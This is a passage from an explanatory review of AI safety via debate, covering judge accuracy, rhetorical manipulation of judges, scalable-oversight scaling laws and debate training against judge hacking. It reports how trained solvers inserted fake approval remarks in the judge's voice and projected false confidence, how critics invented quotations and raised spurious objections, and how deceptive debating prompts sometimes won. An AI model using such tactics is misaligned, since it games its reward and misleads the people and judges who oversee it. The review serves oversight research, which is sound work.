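- **The critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.** Otherwise it has nothing to add. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge was alone.
- **The judge checks what the critic says.** A critic might claim that a program fails on an empty list. A good judge works through that case, while a poor one only notes that the two models disagree.

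In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but debate still failed in two, so this advantage isn't enough to make debate work.

Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. In each pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, which may explain their success instead. A random ranking of the five pairings would put those three on top one time in ten.

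In the successful pairings, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's, so an evaluator who just accepted the critic's opinion would have done about as well. The critics in this study had no reason to lie. If they had, accepting their opinions would have been a poor method of oversight.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. For labelling solutions, a single criticism therefore works about as well and takes less computation. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second consultant. Judges were still less accurate than with debate, so the extra computation doesn't explain debate's advantage there.

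### Can rhetoric sway the judge?

A debater might also win by arguing in a more persuasive style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Both used the same facts and could not invent evidence.

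In 64 of the 68 dialogues, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring (trying to fix an early impression in the judge's mind), logical fallacies, technical jargon, or longer arguments. Each of 369 people read one dialogue and named the culprit.

The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when it used a technique and 50% of the time when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point shift is about half that difference. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which techniques work.

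The researchers also selected the dialogues for their effect, keeping one only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The average attempt to use these techniques would probably affect people less. But a model could select its arguments in the same way to win, so the result is still relevant to deliberate manipulation.

The judges were not very accurate. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This means they chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell a true accusation from a false one. Liu and colleagues interpret the preference for the first speaker as a strong effect of speaking order, but the order never changed within a story, so the first speaker may have had the more plausible suspect in these four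 stories. The study has no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped the judges.

Recognising manipulation might help judges resist it. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But judges answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

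### As debaters outgrow the judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested how well judges perform as debaters become more capable. The study gave each language model one Elo rating as a debater and another as a judge, then compared both with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between models' answers. The debate questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

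On one question set, Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that a judge's accuracy depends mainly on its own ability, not the debaters' skill. The researchers had expected debaters' ratings to stay flat as capability increased in an adversarial game, presumably because a more skilful liar also faces a more skilful opponent. They found similar patterns on two other question sets, but on a fourth, more capable models were hardly better in either role.

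A weak judge can still do badly. Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate the success of a chain in which a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then judges the next. If the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the first judge in general ability, a chain with the best number of steps succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two sides. The rate falls further for stronger models. Because the options include a single step, the first judge could not do better by judging the strongest model directly.

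The estimate assumes that each debater tries to expose the other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what users like, which may differ from the ability that matters for judging.

### Why do the results conflict?

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what the judges already knew. Debate worked well when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge or cite references. Carro and colleagues' human judges also benefited, because they knew little about the topics and the debates gave them new facts. The larger AI judges in the same study already knew most of those facts. In Elasky and colleagues' study, nothing was hidden, but the strong critics could find mistakes the judges had missed.

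The baseline also affects the results. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. assigned their consultants a side, which can favour debate, while Elasky et al. let theirs choose. Studies that compare judges only with their own earlier answers avoid this problem, but their results depend on how often the judges start out wrong.

When judging debates, some small models favour the first argument regardless of its content, and others repeat a critic's claims without checking them. Either tendency can cancel out the benefit of a good argument.

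Other differences remain unexplained. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85%, but after the same debates GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to them. But human judges also improved, although they were probably at the largest disadvantage. It is also unclear why a human profile helped GPT-4o in one study while assigned beliefs left most of the large models close to 50% in the other. Nor is it clear why consultancy seemed to harm the accuracy of people with mainstream views on COVID-19 but not that of sceptics.

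To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same judges the same questions with and without the debaters' sources, and compare debate with open consultancy in both conditions. They would also need debaters that try hard to win. The models in these experiments argued as instructed but were not trained against the judge, so a judge who resisted them might not resist a debater that had learned the judge's weaknesses.

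## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Debates are harder to judge when the debaters have been trained to win. Over thousands of debates, a model argues in many ways, and training makes the winning ones more common, including those that win only because the judge makes a mistake.

Suppose that half of a model's solutions are right, and that a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. However, the judge accepts 85% of wrong solutions that contain the sentence "I have checked this by substitution". If the untrained model writes that sentence in only 1% of its wrong solutions, the judge is right about 85% of the time, and an evaluator may never notice the flaw. A model rewarded for every accepted solution will probably learn to write the sentence every time. The judge then accepts 88% of all solutions instead of 55%, although no more of them are right.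 The model also has little to gain from solving the problem, since the judge now accepts wrong solutions almost as often as right ones.

**Reward hacking** means raising a reward by exploiting errors in how it is calculated rather than by doing the task better. Reward hacking is called **judge hacking** when the reward comes from a judge's verdicts. The usual sign is that reward rises while accuracy falls, which evaluators can see only if they know the right answers.

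Training is also what Irving and colleagues proposed debate for.

### Early training with a hidden text

In 2023, Anthropic described an early attempt to train debaters through self-play. The researchers also trained the judge, using questions whose answers they knew. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that earlier training of this kind had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

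Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points after the debaters were trained to win. The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, that could read a short story hidden from the judge. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to write whichever speech in each pair left the judge more confident in that side, regardless of whether that side was correct.

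Consultants trained to persuade the same judge showed no such trend. Double consultancy, in which the judge sees a case for each side but no rebuttals, didn't show it either, although it closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy.

An ordinary GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the untrained consultant 72% of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time. The researchers had corrected this weakness beforehand by training the judge on human verdicts from earlier studies.

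Because the judge could not see the story, some of the 4 points may come from better quotations instead of better reasoning. The researchers also assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiment can't show whether training to win makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested exactly that at Google DeepMind, with nothing hidden from the judge except the players' private reasoning. (Kenton also led the 2024 study of weak judges.) RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Each debate has four steps:

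1. The solver, called Alice, reasons privately about a mathematics problem and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, called Bob, reads the problem and the written solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

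One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. It can solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The solver starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it, so a weaker model ends up supervising a stronger one.

The problems come from a private collection and are similar to those in the AIME competition. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to measure accuracy, but not to compute the debaters' rewards.

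They compared debate with two other kinds of training. The baseline has no critic, so the judge reads only the solution. In the other, a program rewards the solver when its final answer matches the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on how much a solver could learn from a judge.

### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues say that a judge is being hacked when its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls during training. The MCC measures how closely the verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula uses the numbers of right answers accepted (TP) and rejected (FN), and of wrong answers accepted (FP) and rejected (TN):

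MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The table shows invented verdicts on 100 solutions, of which 75 are right.

| | Before hacking | Solver hacks the judge | Critic hacks the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 65 | 74 | 15 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 1 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 20 | 3 | 24 |
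| Solver's average reward | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% | 39% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

In the first column, the MCC is (65 × 20 − 5 × 10) / √(70 × 75 × 25 × 30), or 0.63. When the solver hacks the judge, accuracy falls by only 8 points, because most answers are right and the judge accepts nearly everything. The MCC falls by more than half. The MCC also falls when the critic gets the judge to reject nearly everything, so we can use it to detect hacking by either player.

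### What did the critic add?

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the solver's accuracy dropped from its peak. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

On problems kept out of the training, accuracy peaked at 0.7263 for the baseline, 0.7474 for debate and 0.7730 for training on true answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit:

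(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 45%

That 45% reflects a gain of only about two percentage points. The figure is also uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single run. If the true limit were 0.7585, the lower end of its interval, the same gain would make up about 66% of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues think it is more important that accuracy stayed high. A developer with an answer key could stop the baseline's training at its peak and lose only those two points. But developers would use an AI judge mainly where they have no answer key, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall.

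The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the debate runs differ in word limits and prompts. The statistical analysis gives debate a 99.87% probability of having the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Differences in training speed may also explain some of the benefit. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, so each step changed the model less, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone could delay hacking and perhaps also raise the peak. A baseline trained at the same lower rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

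The researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training to find out which was still improving. The solver seemed to improve for about the first 40% of the steps and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycles. But the opponents were at most 5% of training apart, so a longer cycle could have gone unnoticed. The stable MCC also applies only to this solver and critic, so it doesn't measure exploitability.

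### How the players tried to win

The solver in the baseline learned to write as if others had already approved its work. By 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't part of that version. By 60%, nearly all of them did. The solver also took unjustified shortcuts, wrote in a very confident tone and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the same period and became more superficial.

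In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, at various times of day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first in the afternoon and got 128. It added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. For each set of *k* letters remaining from the first seven, there are therefore *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704.

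With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts but didn't develop the same hacking behaviours. But in early experiments without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restricts the players.

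Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. Under the limit, a critic that finds a subtle error may have to leave out the steps that a weak judge needs to understand it.

Within the limit, the critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, which convinced the judge, and it complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. The complaints about ambiguity sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. In most runs, the researchers prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded at first but rarely by the end of training, because conceding earned it no reward. When the researchers instead told it to argue against the solution, it ended up behaving the same way.

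The reward also overrode a worse instruction, which was to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. The solver's accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak, with or without a critic. Apparently, it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, because a goal that a model has learned in training may be harder to override than a sentence in a prompt.

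### A weaker judge and a further round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

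The arguments got worse. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The solver used bold type, capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to check.

The judge may also limit what a critic can learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic and used the true answers in its reward. It learned reasonably well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved slowly when its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers. This result suggests that may not be enough, because a critic may classify an answer correctly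 and still fail to convince the judge.

### Does persuasion carry over to new questions?

A model trained on an answer key can memorise solutions that don't help with new problems. Kenton and colleagues found a much larger gap between the solver's reward on training problems and its reward on new ones when the solver learned from true answers than when it learned from the judge.

That also applies to hacking, so it isn't necessarily an advantage for judges. When the researchers trained the baseline on a fifth of the problems, its reward on the training problems rose faster and its accuracy on new ones was worse. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. A trick the model learns on a few problems could therefore work on most others.

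Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) make a more hopeful claim in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They kept the debating model fixed and evolved its instructions, starting with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates about a story hidden from the judge. The researchers then discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest.

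In one version, a prompt's rating rose when it won debates. In the other, two prompts worked as a team, and their rating rose when the judge reached the right answer. The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94% smaller for the prompts selected for winning than for the team prompts, and they did at least as well on the test questions.

A smaller gap is weak evidence of better reasoning, though. The prompts selected for winning were never rated on the true answers, so they had less chance to fit the training questions, some of which came in sets of only three or five. Reedi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. But that figure covers all seven families, including one they deliberately kept bad as a control, and very bad prompts make a high correlation easier to get. In one run, the deceptive prompts overtook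 the rational ones in the last two generations. The study stopped there, so we don't know whether deception would have kept its lead or whether judges would have become less accurate.

### Better answers from a hacked judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. By Kenton and colleagues' account, the solver's answers in that experiment became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse because the critic learned to make spurious objections.

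A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because a reward can be wrong most of the time and still favour right answers. In the last column of the table of verdicts, the critic has got the judge to reject most right answers. But the judge still accepts 20% of right answers and only 4% of wrong ones, so the solver does better by being right. In the middle column, where the solver has hacked the judge, the judge accepts 99% of right answers and 88% of wrong ones, so the solver gains much less from an extra right answer.

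This kind of hacking by a dishonest critic may be tolerable if the developer only uses the solver's answers and those answers improve. But a developer who relies on the debates to decide which answers to trust would reject many good ones. They would also have trained a model to mislead people, since the same model often plays both solver and critic.

### Does the critic need training?

In a 2026 study, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training so they could adjust each player separately. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. To imitate a better-trained critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that most lowered the judge's confidence in a solution. To imitate a better-trained solver, they favoured the solutions that best survived the critiques.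 Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500, which is why they used so few.

Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone improved accuracy by about 20 points on abstract puzzles. On programming problems, it raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, as in reward hacking. Adding a critic counteracted this on the programming problems and on formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs. Debate did better than a solver given the same number of extra tokens for thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

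Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive because its method can't detect small improvements. A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques.

In one example, a program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. In the weaker critique, the critic tried a few small cases and decided that the formula happened to work, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In the stronger critique, the critic tried three points in a row, starting in the middle, and claimed that the true average is 4 but the formula gives 6. The judge's confidence dropped to zero. The program was wrong, but so was the critique, and the judge didn't notice the critic's mistake. The true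 average is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other end.

Kenton and colleagues' results conflict with the finding that an ordinary critic is enough. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment selected among solutions to one question at a time, so a solver couldn't discover a trick on one question and use it on the next. In real training, a solver can do this, and a frozen critic would never learn to expose the trick. Arcadia Alignment mentions the same limitation.

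### Harder problems, stronger judges or shorter critiques?

At least three differences could explain why the judge held up in the DeepMind experiment but not in the one by Wells and colleagues.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the task. They say that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and that this is probably why the researchers handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems may also encourage a critic to be dishonest. If 95% of the solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win only one debate in 20, and has to make false objections to win more. An honest critic had more real mistakes to find at DeepMind, where at least a quarter of the answers were wrong even at the solver's best.

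The evidence on the judge's strength is more direct. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge but kept the same problems, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations, much as the critic in the other study raised spurious objections. The judge's MCC also fell faster. A weak judge is therefore enough to make a critic behave this way, even on hard problems.

The word limit matters too, because the DeepMind critic won nearly every debate without it. But it only protects against a judge's preference for long arguments. The critic that bluffed against the weakened judge also had a word limit, and a false accusation can be very short, so a limit alone probably would not have stopped the spurious objections.

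These comparisons can't settle the question, because the two studies also used different models and training methods. A better test would use the same solver, critic and training method throughout, vary problem difficulty, the judge and the word limit separately, and run each setup several times.

### Tasks without an answer key

The main results all concern mathematics with checkable answers, but developers would mostly want debate for other work, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one in such work. Using human judges may not solve this problem, since rhetorical techniques also shifted people's verdicts in the study of detective stories.

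Mathematics can be harder to judge in one respect, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and faulty reasoning may still lead to the right one. Even after the critic points out a real mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. On a task where the reasoning itself counts, one clear mistake could be enough to decide the verdict.

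The word limit may be a bigger obstacle on open-ended tasks, because a critic could hardly explain in 150 words what is wrong with a long research report, let alone deal with an obfuscated argument.

Developers who train on such tasks could mix in some problems with known answers, leave those answers out of the reward, and track the judge's MCC on them. They would have good reason to stop if the MCC fell, but a stable MCC would be less informative, because the model might have found a weakness that the judge shows only on the tasks without known answers.
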